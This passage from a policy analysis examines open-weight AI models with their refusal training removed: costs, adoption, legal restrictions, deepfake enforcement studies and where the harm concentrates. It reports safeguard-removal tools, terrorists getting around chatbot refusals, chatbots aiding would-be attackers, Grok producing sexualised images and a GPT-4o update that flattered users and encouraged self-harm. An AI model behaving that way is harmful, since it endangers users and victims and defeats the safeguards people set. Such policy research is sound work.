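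Real costs also depend on how much a model writes while reasoning, so an open-weight model isn't always cheaper. The testing firm Artificial Analysis spent $3,658 running its benchmark on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and $2,407 on the closed Gemini 4 Argon.

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to the research group Epoch AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 in under 18 months. The decline is steepest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

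The prices customers pay have fallen more slowly, partly because many customers spend the savings on better models. American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March, according to data from the payments company Ramp in Fortune (2026). They have recently shifted away from the best models, whose share of use fell from 53% to 45% in about a month.

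The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that these falling prices make open models less of a threat than they appear. This is a reasonable claim about competition between companies, but many of the same improvements in chips and software make open-weight models cheaper to run.

Google's free users now get Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a model for which developers pay 15 times as much per token as for Haiku 5.5. It is weaker than Google's two larger Gemini 4 models, but Google recommends it for everyday work. For people who are content with a free tier, the price can't fall any further, but a company can still raise their usage limits, give them a better model or refuse less often. In the film experiment, known pirates kept pirating even when the legal package was free, so we shouldn't expect too much from the free price alone.

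### Price alone doesn't explain the choice between open and closed models

Price alone does not determine which models people use. Demirer and colleagues found that in December 2025, open-weight models cost almost 90% less than closed models with similar test scores but accounted for only about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens. Nagle and Yue (2025) also found that customers often kept using a closed model when a cheaper open one scored higher.

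In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle gives several reasons why companies don't use open models more. Companies have built their systems around a closed model and would have to rebuild them to switch. Some worry about reliability, security or regulation, and others wrongly believe that using an open model makes their data public. This inertia helps safeguarded services only by keeping the customers they already have.

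By June 2026, open-weight models handled 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter that could be classed as open or closed, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. These models were already far cheaper in December, so price alone can't explain the rise. He notes that their use jumps when new open-weight models come out, which suggests that quality mattered. OpenRouter accounts for only about 1% of spending on hosted models, and its customers are unusually willing to switch, so the wider market has probably moved less.

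### How far behind is a model at home?

The best open-weight models have nearly caught up with the best closed ones, but few people could run them at home. In 2025 open models took about 13 weeks to match a new closed model's scores, down from 27 weeks a year earlier, according to Nagle and Yue's figures. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, when the best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, was at 58. Willison writes that no open-weight model had come so close to the top of this index before. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the gap has probably widened again.

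The largest open-weight models are too big to run on most home computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, while a good gaming graphics card has 16 or 24. With the same compression, a model with 8 billion parameters, the most common size among altered models, needs about 4 gigabytes. Most home users are therefore choosing between a leading hosted model and a small open one. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

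Removing a model's refusal training can also damage its other abilities, and how much depends on the method. A typical altered model's small size probably lowers its quality more than the alteration does.

Running a model at home rarely saves money for someone who has to buy the hardware. If a suitable graphics card costs $500, that money would buy about 1.4 million short exchanges with Claude Haiku 5.5. People who already own a gaming computer pay only for electricity, though they also have to spend time installing the model. For them, a cheaper hosted service barely changes the comparison, because both options are already close to free.

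### A better model helps only with the tasks it will do

In the worked example, a user facing a $20 price and 40% refusals chose only the model without safeguards, which was worth $65. Suppose the safeguarded service improves until each task it answers is worth $1.50 instead of $1. The service alone is then worth $90 − $20 = $70, and using both models is worth $90 + $28 − $25 = $93. The user subscribes but keeps the model without safeguards for the 40 refused tasks.

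Improving the safeguarded service's quality, like lowering its price, doesn't help with the tasks it refuses, where the altered model still adds $28 of value for $5 worth of effort. If open-weight models also improve, so that the altered model is worth 90 cents a task, it becomes worth having once the service refuses about 5.6% of requests, instead of 7%.

Better quality also matters less for some kinds of work. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers use models close to the frontier, while people use considerably weaker ones for role-play and translation. Many people who use models without safeguards for fiction may therefore be satisfied with a small one. Security researchers have more to gain from a better model, because a wrong answer can waste hours of their time.

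Users may also stay with the first model that does a task well. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active five months later, a far higher share than among people who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues think the early group had found a model that solved a problem no earlier one could, though these users may simply have been more committed. If Aubakirova and colleagues are right, safeguarded services are at a disadvantage on tasks they refuse, because the first model to help may be one without safeguards.

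### Privacy, offline use and ownership

Someone who runs a model at home doesn't have to trust a company with their conversations and can use it without an internet connection. A hosted service can't match these advantages by cutting its price. If keeping a task private is worth 40 cents to the user in the example, the home model is worth $1.10 to them on that task, more than the $1 they would get from a free hosted service that answers everything.

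A downloaded model also stays the same until the user changes it. Google scheduled the price of Gemini 4 Argon to double on 1 December 2026, less than two months after launch. GitHub closed a service that gave programmers access to many models, and Willison learned of the closure only when one of his automated jobs failed. Users lost access to Claude Fable 5 for nineteen days because of a government order. A company could promise notice of price rises and closures, but it can't rule out government intervention.

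Ordinary open-weight models have all of these advantages too, so AI companies could compete for these users by publishing good small models with refusal training. The companies with the best models may be the least willing to do so. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) found that a 10-point lead over the best open model on a common test was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that a developer would publish its own model. A developer that publishes a model also gives up the ability to monitor its use.

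## What can legal restrictions do about models that are already public?

The law can do very little about a copy that someone has already downloaded. It has more power over companies that host models, run them for customers or build products on them, and it can still affect which models developers publish next. Nobody seems to have measured how such laws affect the use of text models without safeguards. The best evidence comes from sexual deepfakes, where governments have sued, fined and seized sites, yet traffic to the biggest ones has not fallen much.

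| Where the law can act | Examples in force in December 2026 | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | EU duties on developers; voluntary testing in the US | Copies people already have |
| Hosting and distribution | EU, UK and US duties to remove certain illegal content | Copies on other hosts or passed on privately |
| Running models for customers | China's security checks on public chatbots | Models that people run themselves |
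| Applications | UK age checks for sites that make nude images | Sites that ignore the regulator |
| Possession and use | US and UK crimes of sharing sexual deepfakes | Crimes that nobody detects |
| Computing power | US export licences for advanced chips | Small models on home computers |

### Rules for publishing a model

The EU has the most demanding rules on release. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless their models are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", in which case they must also assess and reduce that risk.

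These duties barely affect people who remove safeguards. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a leading open-weight model costs vastly more than removing its safeguards, which takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, according to a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

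In the United States, federal testing before release is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 lets companies submit their most advanced models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* by the law firm King & Spalding. The White House framework of August 2026 does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

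Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the federal government access to their models for testing, but the government could not block a release or order a developer to fix what the tests found. The Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models would also override state AI laws, Stan reported. Some of those laws already require large developers to publish safety plans. The proposed Great American AI Act would put similar requirements into federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

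Britain has no general AI law and does not require a licence to publish weights. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the Chinese public, so they apply more to running a chatbot than to publishing a model. Chinese policy encourages open release, though the House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

Any government requirement has to apply before an open-weight model is published, because the developer can't withdraw it afterward. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight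 model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

### Washington's argument over Chinese models

The American fight over open weights in 2026 was mostly about China and only partly about safeguards. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) says the listing would have effectively barred American companies from using the labs' models without a licence. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived such efforts, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions.

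A listing might have achieved less than that. Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, is already on the Entity List, yet Hugging Face's security team and Andrew Ng's team both used its GLM-5.2 that summer. The list mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a company, not what they may download from it.

The industry letter of 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), responded to the threat of a ban. The version with the first 25 signatories concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It still argues against a ban, on the grounds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can examine open models for flaws. It also warns that a few closed models would become single points of failure. Many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software,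 and cheap open models bring them business.

Google and OpenAI signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then set out Anthropic's own position, writing that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, in which companies copy American models by training on their answers, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

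Amodei's best argument against banning American businesses from using Chinese models is that a ban would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He also rejects the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years. His proposals would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, though he says protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his aim.

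The administration backed off the bans it was considering for now, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. It settled on supporting open weights while opposing covert distillation. Axios expected this distinction to become the basis for action against particular Chinese companies (*White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that there was still no general ban by mid-October.

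Congress is considering narrower proposals. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, or "derivative" models made by altering, compressing or merging those models. The administration has also discussed making companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

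These measures could change what companies do even though anyone could still download the models. A software firm that sells to the Pentagon would have to find out whether any model in its product is derived from a Chinese one, and many firms would find it easier to avoid such models. But *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies in the House investigation used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. If those companies switched to American models, the number of people using models without safeguards would stay the same.

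### Taking models off hosting sites

Restrictions on hosting are more promising, because people get models from a small number of sites. A few accounts also do much of the repackaging that makes altered text models easy to run. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found similar concentration among image models. It counted almost 35,000 add-on models that each reproduce a particular person's appearance, most of them on a single site. Together the models had just under 15 million downloads. Of more than 2,000 that the researchers examined in detail, 96% depicted women.

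That site banned all deepfake models of real people in May 2025. About 5,000 of them then reappeared on a general model-hosting site, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). That is about a seventh of the 35,000, so if the two counts are comparable, most of the banned models did not reappear there, although people usually cite the number as evidence that bans don't work. The rest may have moved to smaller sites or private channels, or nobody may have saved them.

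The ban did not affect anyone who already had a copy of a model, but it may have stopped some newcomers, who would have had to know that the model existed and look for it somewhere less obvious. No study appears to have measured how many fewer people made deepfakes after the ban.

No law ordered this ban either. In the EU, a host must act when someone notifies it of illegal content, but an altered text model isn't illegal in itself, so hosts can carry it. A government that wanted these models removed would first have to define them. It could not rely on labels such as "uncensored", because uploaders would stop using those labels.

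### What happened when a deepfake hub closed

The most careful study of legal action against AI-made material is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). On 28 April 2025 the US House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn service. The two events were too close together to separate their effects, so the study treats them as one shock.

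Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. For each site, they compared the section where people shared or requested deepfakes with a synthetic control built from the site's other pornography sections. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for those other sections, as the study of Netflix in Indonesia did.

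| Site and section | Average weekly change against the synthetic control | Chance of so large a gap without any effect |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more posts, 111 more contributors | 4% |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 more posts, 11 more contributors | 2% |
| Website B, fakes | 17 more posts | 54% |
| Website B, celebrities | 65 fewer posts | 17% |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more posts | 10% |

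In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% asked for a sexual deepfake, mostly of a private individual such as a girlfriend, colleague or classmate. The researchers conclude that the closure and the new law moved activity to other sites rather than suppressing it.

Sharing clearly did not fall on these sites, but the data don't show that the closure caused the increases. The gap on Website A opened in mid-March, weeks before the House vote, possibly because people anticipated the law or because a British compliance deadline fell on 16 March. The increase there, about 17,000 extra posts in 23 weeks, also looks too large to have come entirely from people who had left MrDeepfakes, where an earlier study had counted fewer than 49,000 posts in total.

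Better image generators are another possible cause. If AI tools improved during 2025, deepfake sections would have grown faster than other pornography even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open, and the synthetic control can't correct for that because it consists of the other pornography. The study also doesn't measure how much sharing ended when MrDeepfakes closed, so total sharing could have fallen while these three sites grew.

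The study also tested only the threat of enforcement, since the researchers found no evidence that anyone was taking material down. Platforms' duty to remove images within 48 hours of a victim's request began only on 19 May 2026, a year after the law was signed, according to NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*. That June, the US government used the Act to seize two sites with thousands of fake nude images of famous women, and French police arrested someone in Nice, National Law Review reports. Repeating the study for the summer of 2026 would give better evidence of what the law can do.

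### Suing and fining the toolmakers

Governments have also taken legal action against "nudify" sites, which turn an uploaded photograph into a fake nude. These sites are applications, like the commercial role-play and hacking sites that run on models without safeguards. San Francisco's city attorney sued a group of operators, and by June 2025 ten sites had gone offline. One company accepted a $100,000 penalty and a permanent ban on running such sites, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025).

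The city attorney later gave a more modest account of the case in an interview with Indicator (*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Eleven sites had shut down, "at least in California". Two of the eight defendants who had received court papers had settled. The city expected to win by default against three that hadn't responded, and it was still trying to serve one more.

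Overall traffic to nudify sites has not fallen. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten of the leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 such sites with over 40 million unique visitors a month. Traffic might have grown faster without the lawsuits, but neither count includes a comparison group that could test this.

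The sites depend on ordinary companies. Indicator found that five of the ten used the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, six let visitors log in with a Google account, and Meta carried more than 25,000 advertisements for nudifiers in 2025. These companies have assets and reputations to protect, so a legal threat is more likely to work on them than on an operator nobody can find. MrDeepfakes closed after losing a supplier. Cutting off advertising would have limited effect on existing users, though, since ISD found that 52% of traffic to the top ten sites came from people going there directly.

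An experiment suggests that large platforms respond to legal pressure. University of Michigan researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own rules on non-consensual nudity. X removed the images reported for copyright far more quickly, according to the School of Information's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*. The TAKE IT DOWN Act now gives platforms a similar reason to act quickly, since they risk a penalty of $53,088 for each violation.

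### Age checks and the sites that skip them

When only some sites obey a law, those that do can lose visitors. Britain's age checks for pornography took effect on 25 July 2025, and within two weeks daily British visits to Pornhub had fallen by 47%, from 3.6 million to 1.9 million, according to Similarweb figures reported by DESIblitz. Pornhub later put the fall at 77%, according to BBC News' *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*.

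Some of those visitors presumably gave up, some went to sites that don't check, and some used a VPN. Traffic figures for a single site can't separate these groups. Pornhub also has a reason to emphasise its losses, because it is campaigning for devices, rather than websites, to check ages. Ofcom, the British regulator, says the ten most popular sites all check ages. But those ten receive only a quarter of British visits to adult sites.

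Compliance is much worse among nudify sites. ISD could reach 163 of them from Britain on 1 April 2026, and only two checked their users' ages. In November 2025, Ofcom had fined one provider £50,000 for not checking ages (Ofcom, 2025).

Rules that burden only law-abiding AI services could increase demand for the alternatives. If a government required proof of identity to use any mainstream chatbot, people who value their privacy would have a new reason to run a model at home. Trusted access programmes avoid this problem because only people who want fewer refusals have to identify themselves.

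### Punishing use and limiting computing power

Laws that punish harmful acts, whichever tool someone uses, are the easiest to justify. Hacking and fraud are crimes in all four jurisdictions, with or without AI. Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been a crime in England and Wales since January 2024, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act created a similar offence across the US. Such laws don't restrict legitimate users, but they work only if offenders expect to be caught. File sharers in Sweden stopped worrying within months when nobody was caught. Hacking was already illegal in South Korea when attackers broke into several of its largest banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, reportedly using a tool running on a DeepSeek model, according to the House committees.

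A government could also punish possession of a model. Britain announced in February 2025 that it would make it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate sexual images of children, punishable by up to five years in prison. Such a ban is workable for a tool with no legitimate purpose, but less so for an altered general-purpose text model, which a novelist, a security researcher and a fraudster can all use. Police would also have to search private computers to find copies.

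Controls on computing power affect future models more than existing ones. US export rules limit China's access to advanced chips, and Amodei argues that without those chips China cannot train models more powerful than America's. But the typical altered model runs on a gaming graphics card, which no government is likely to restrict. A US rule on exporting model weights, published in the last days of the Biden administration, exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

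### What restriction would cost legitimate users

*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists three professional uses that a broad restriction would endanger: analysis of sensitive data, work in regulated industries and authorised security testing. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its own systems, the work combined sensitive data analysis with authorised security testing. The investigation relied on GLM-5.2, which a ban on Chinese models could have kept out of American companies.

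Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in the US would not slow China down, and that most governments, universities and start-ups, which can't afford to train a leading model, would build on Chinese ones instead. This argument is persuasive against a ban on American releases, but much less so against a testing requirement that applies to every model sold or used in the US.

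Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also replies to the industry letter. It agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that open models shouldn't be exempt from duties to reduce risk, because their ordinary use carries foreseeable risks, just as closed models' does. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes placing more of the responsibility on companies that provide access to models and abandoning export controls. This would spare developers and researchers, but it can't restrict people who run a model themselves.

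### Are model weights speech?

In the United States, a law against publishing weights would also face a constitutional challenge. An article in Lawfare argues that language models are models of human expression and therefore a form of "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply their strictest test, which requires the government to show a compelling reason and restrict no more than necessary. The article accepts that lawmakers could still regulate AI systems if they are precise about what they restrict.

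The main precedent is a case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the State Department refused permission under its export rules. He sued, and a district court held that both his academic paper and his source code were speech, according to a separate Lawfare article. The obvious objection to treating weights the same way is that people write and read source code to communicate ideas, whereas no one can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Publishing weights gives people a working system more than it explains how the system works. But researchers also publish weights so that others can study them, and a court might give that purpose some protection.

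Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights count as speech and suggests designing any licensing system as if they did. In a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court required such systems to decide quickly, put the burden of proof on the censor and allow prompt review by a court. Similar protections would make a licence for publishing weights slower to enforce but easier to defend in court. The free-speech objection is much weaker against laws on fraud or deepfakes, because they punish harmful uses of a model, not its publication.

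### Old copies and future releases

A law on future releases can't remove the altered models already in circulation, but it could stop more capable ones from replacing them. At present, someone soon removes the safeguards from each capable new open-weight model. If developers withheld the most dangerous models, the existing altered copies would remain as useful as they are today while safeguarded models, including those that defenders use, improved.

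This would matter little to people who write erotic fiction with a small model, but much more to a hacker, because a model's value for finding and exploiting software flaws depends on how it compares with the defenders' tools. Release rules therefore have the most effect where the danger comes from a model's capability.

One country's rules would probably delay public access to dangerous models only briefly. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was considered too dangerous for general release. Five months later, according to the House committees, an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. An American law would not have stopped Zhipu, a Chinese company, from publishing it. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global to work, and hopes that China would cooperate at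 least on preventing biological weapons attacks, which threaten it too.

Developers could instead try to build safeguards that are hard to remove, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model learns less about how to cause harm. Casper and colleagues report that this has worked well in some tests on biology and poorly in another, and they expect that enough retraining can undo the safeguards of any model. Such methods would make safeguards harder to remove without requiring a regulator to find every copy, but developers have to apply them before release, so they also come too late for models that are already public.

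## Would drawing away most users prevent most of the harm?

Drawing away most users would probably not prevent most of the harm, because a small number of users may cause most of it, and they are the least likely to switch. The number of users is a poorer guide to harm from AI than to losses from piracy. A pirated film costs its owner at most one sale, so if piracy falls by a fifth, the industry's losses fall by roughly a fifth too, whoever stops pirating. But one person with an AI model may write gruesome stories that harm nobody, while another plans an attack that kills dozens of people.

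Film companies would also welcome the heaviest pirates as customers, but a safeguarded AI service is designed to refuse what the most dangerous users want, so it can't attract them without giving up its safeguards. Piracy mainly hurts companies, which can respond by offering a better product, whereas the victims of AI misuse usually have nothing to offer the person who harms them.

### An example with 100 users

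Suppose that 100 people use models without safeguards. Ninety are ordinary users who together cause 10% of the harm, and ten are dangerous users who cause the other 90%. (All these numbers are invented.)

If better safeguarded access leads 40% of the ordinary users and none of the dangerous ones to switch, it removes 36 of the 100 users. Harm falls by only 4%, because ordinary users cause just 10% of it. A legal restriction that stops 20% of each group would remove only 20 users but 20% of the harm.

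More generally, suppose ordinary users cause a share h of the harm, and better access draws away a share a of them and a share d of the dangerous users. Harm then falls by

a × h + d × (1 − h).

If no dangerous users switch, d is zero, and better access can reduce harm by at most h, which is 10% in this example, even if every ordinary user leaves. To match the restriction while drawing away 40% of ordinary users, better access would also have to draw away about 18% of dangerous users.

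The result changes with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Fall in harm from better access | Fall in harm from restriction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 20% |
| Ordinary users cause 50% of the harm | 20% | 20% |
| Ordinary users cause 80% of the harm | 32% | 20% |
| Half of the dangerous users began as ordinary users | 22%, eventually | 20% |
| Restriction stops only 2% of dangerous users | 4% | 3.8% |

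Better access is the more effective option if ordinary users cause more than half of the harm. It can also be more effective if harm begins with casual use. In the fourth row, five of the ten dangerous users started as ordinary ones. Drawing away 40% of ordinary users early enough would keep two of those five from becoming dangerous, which prevents another 18% of the harm. But this assumes that people who would have become dangerous accept the safeguarded service as readily as everyone else, which is doubtful.

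The last row covers a law that criminals easily evade. They may well evade it better than ordinary users do, but better access would do more good only if the law were almost useless against them. The law would do as much good as better access if it stopped just over 2% of the dangerous users.

Even the 4% reduction requires people to stop doing harm once they switch. If the safeguarded service blocks only half of their harmful requests, the reduction is 2%.

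### Terrorists mostly seem to use mainstream chatbots

Nobody has measured how much of the harm from models without safeguards comes from their most dangerous users. Documented cases suggest that the share depends on the type of harm.

Terrorism is the clearest example of concentrated harm. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that monitors how extremists use technology, has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted an act or plot of terrorism, extremism or mass violence. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths, though some of the attackers would presumably have killed people without AI. Many other cases may have gone unrecorded, but the people responsible are still very few.

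However, these people were not necessarily using models without safeguards. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) found that plotters were turning to freely available AI products. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, lists cases from that year including the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, a mass stabbing at a Finnish school and a foiled plot in Singapore.

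The most detailed evidence comes from Nigeria, where Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy interviewed 27 former members of the terrorist group Boko Haram. They said both of the group's main factions used AI to plan attacks and improve weapons, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They named tools including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The factions paid for subscriptions, and trained members got around refusals.

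Very few members used AI themselves because leaders limited it to trusted, trained operators, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). Ordinary fighters sent questions to these operators, who sent back the answers. A handful of accounts could therefore serve a whole armed faction, and a company would never notice them by counting its users.

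Juelich did not measure how much AI increased the group's abilities, and her account depends on what former members remembered and chose to tell her. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that there is little evidence that AI significantly improves terrorists' ability to carry out attacks, which could be right even though they use it a lot. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect to be cumulative rather than revolutionary, and predicts that groups will rely on commercial models, open-source tools and other widely available platforms.

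The documented cases probably overstate how much terrorists prefer mainstream services, because a chatbot company may have records of a suspect's conversations, while no company has records of what someone asked a model running offline. There are signs of interest in models without safeguards. GNET observed Islamic State supporters discussing "dark" language models and asking for advice about them. Michigan Public reported that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research a bombing. Neither report shows that anyone used such a model in an attack.

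If mainstream services are the main source of this kind of harm, the proposal targets the wrong source. These users already have convenient, capable, safeguarded AI, and they use it for the same reasons as everyone else. Drawing more of them to it would prevent harm only if the safeguards worked, and often they don't. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ten leading chatbots with questions from would-be attackers. Eight helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International. Only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of its responses. In a larger test reported by DW, Tech Against Terrorism gave 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses, and 32% produced "genuinely usable" information.

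### Sexual abuse offenders avoid hosted services

People who make sexual images of children with AI, by contrast, are unlikely to switch to hosted services even if those become cheaper or better, because the monitoring that makes the services safer also repels these offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and gets them removed, calls open-source models their "tool of choice" in *Harm without limits* (2026). Some offender forums ban members who try to use hosted services, because the company might trace them. For this group, the example's assumption that no dangerous users switch looks about right.

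Much of the harm here also seems to come from the people who supply everyone else. One forum that IWF examined in December 2025 had 202 models for making this material, and some discussions where offenders share models have had tens of thousands of views. One person can account for several views, but a single supplier can evidently equip many others. In February 2025, police from 19 countries identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 in an operation against one group that distributed AI-generated abuse images.

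*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These counts don't measure the number of offenders, and part of any increase may come from better searching. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* acknowledges that its count of videos depends partly on where its analysts look.

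### Some harm is widespread

Fake nude images of classmates are a different problem, because large numbers of people make them. The IWF reports that in a survey across 11 countries by UNICEF, Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT, at least 1.2 million children said someone had turned pictures of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In a Spanish case, 20 girls came forward as victims and investigators linked 11 boys to making or sharing the images. In a Romanian case, a single student targeted 11 classmates. At the Romanian ratio, 1.2 million victims would mean about 110,000 offenders, and at the Spanish ratio about 660,000. This is a rough calculation from two cases, but a few hundred offenders are unlikely to account for 1.2 million victims.

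Many of the people responsible are young. During a wave of sexual deepfakes in South Korea in 2024, more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. British children are also reporting more fakes. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

The example suggests that better access works best when harm is widespread, but widespread harm isn't enough on its own. A boy who wants a fake nude of a classmate wants something a safeguarded service should refuse, so a cheaper chatbot won't satisfy him. Better access prevents widespread harm only if people came to the model for something else and the harm happened along the way. An example would be someone who wanted a companion for role-play and ended up with a chatbot that encouraged their violent thoughts.

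A mainstream service with weak safeguards can also cause widespread harm. Over 11 days around New Year 2026, Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate extrapolated these estimates from a sample of 20,000 images, which it sorted partly with AI, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The total includes images generated entirely from text as well as altered photographs of real people, so not every image had a real victim.

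Many of the people who made these images would probably never have installed a model at home. They were already on X, where Grok was available and did what they asked. xAI first limited image editing to paying users, and five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. Here the convenient service was the source of the harm, and the remedy was to tighten its safeguards.

There is less evidence about fraud and hacking. The attack on South Korean banks, in which intruders reportedly used a tool running on a DeepSeek model, shows that one group can affect several large institutions at once. The share of applications that *Uncensored Open-weight Models* classed as malicious doesn't measure how many people use those applications or how much damage they do.

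### Would fewer ordinary users weaken the dangerous ones?

Even if dangerous users never switch, they might find it harder to do harm once ordinary users leave. This could happen in three ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

Drawing away most users could reduce the labour, money and attention that go into models without safeguards. Demand does affect supply to some extent. The account that made the most compressed copies of altered models, 36% of the total, takes requests from users and has had about 3,000 public discussions with them, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. A commercial AI service also paid a well-known developer to make an altered model for it, and other people then published 73 repackaged versions. The service's customers in effect helped pay for a model that anyone could download, including people who would never have been customers. If a safeguarded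 service had won those customers over, there might have been less money for the next model.

But removing safeguards now takes so little work that a few enthusiasts can keep up the supply. After a tool automated the process in November 2025, the number of people who had published altered models rose from about 640 to more than 1,055. Some suppliers also don't depend on demand for altered models. One of the three largest repackagers has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and altered models are a small part of its output. According to Michigan Public, the developer of one tool for removing safeguards objects to AI companies' rules on principle and is working to keep the tool available even if hosting sites take altered models down.

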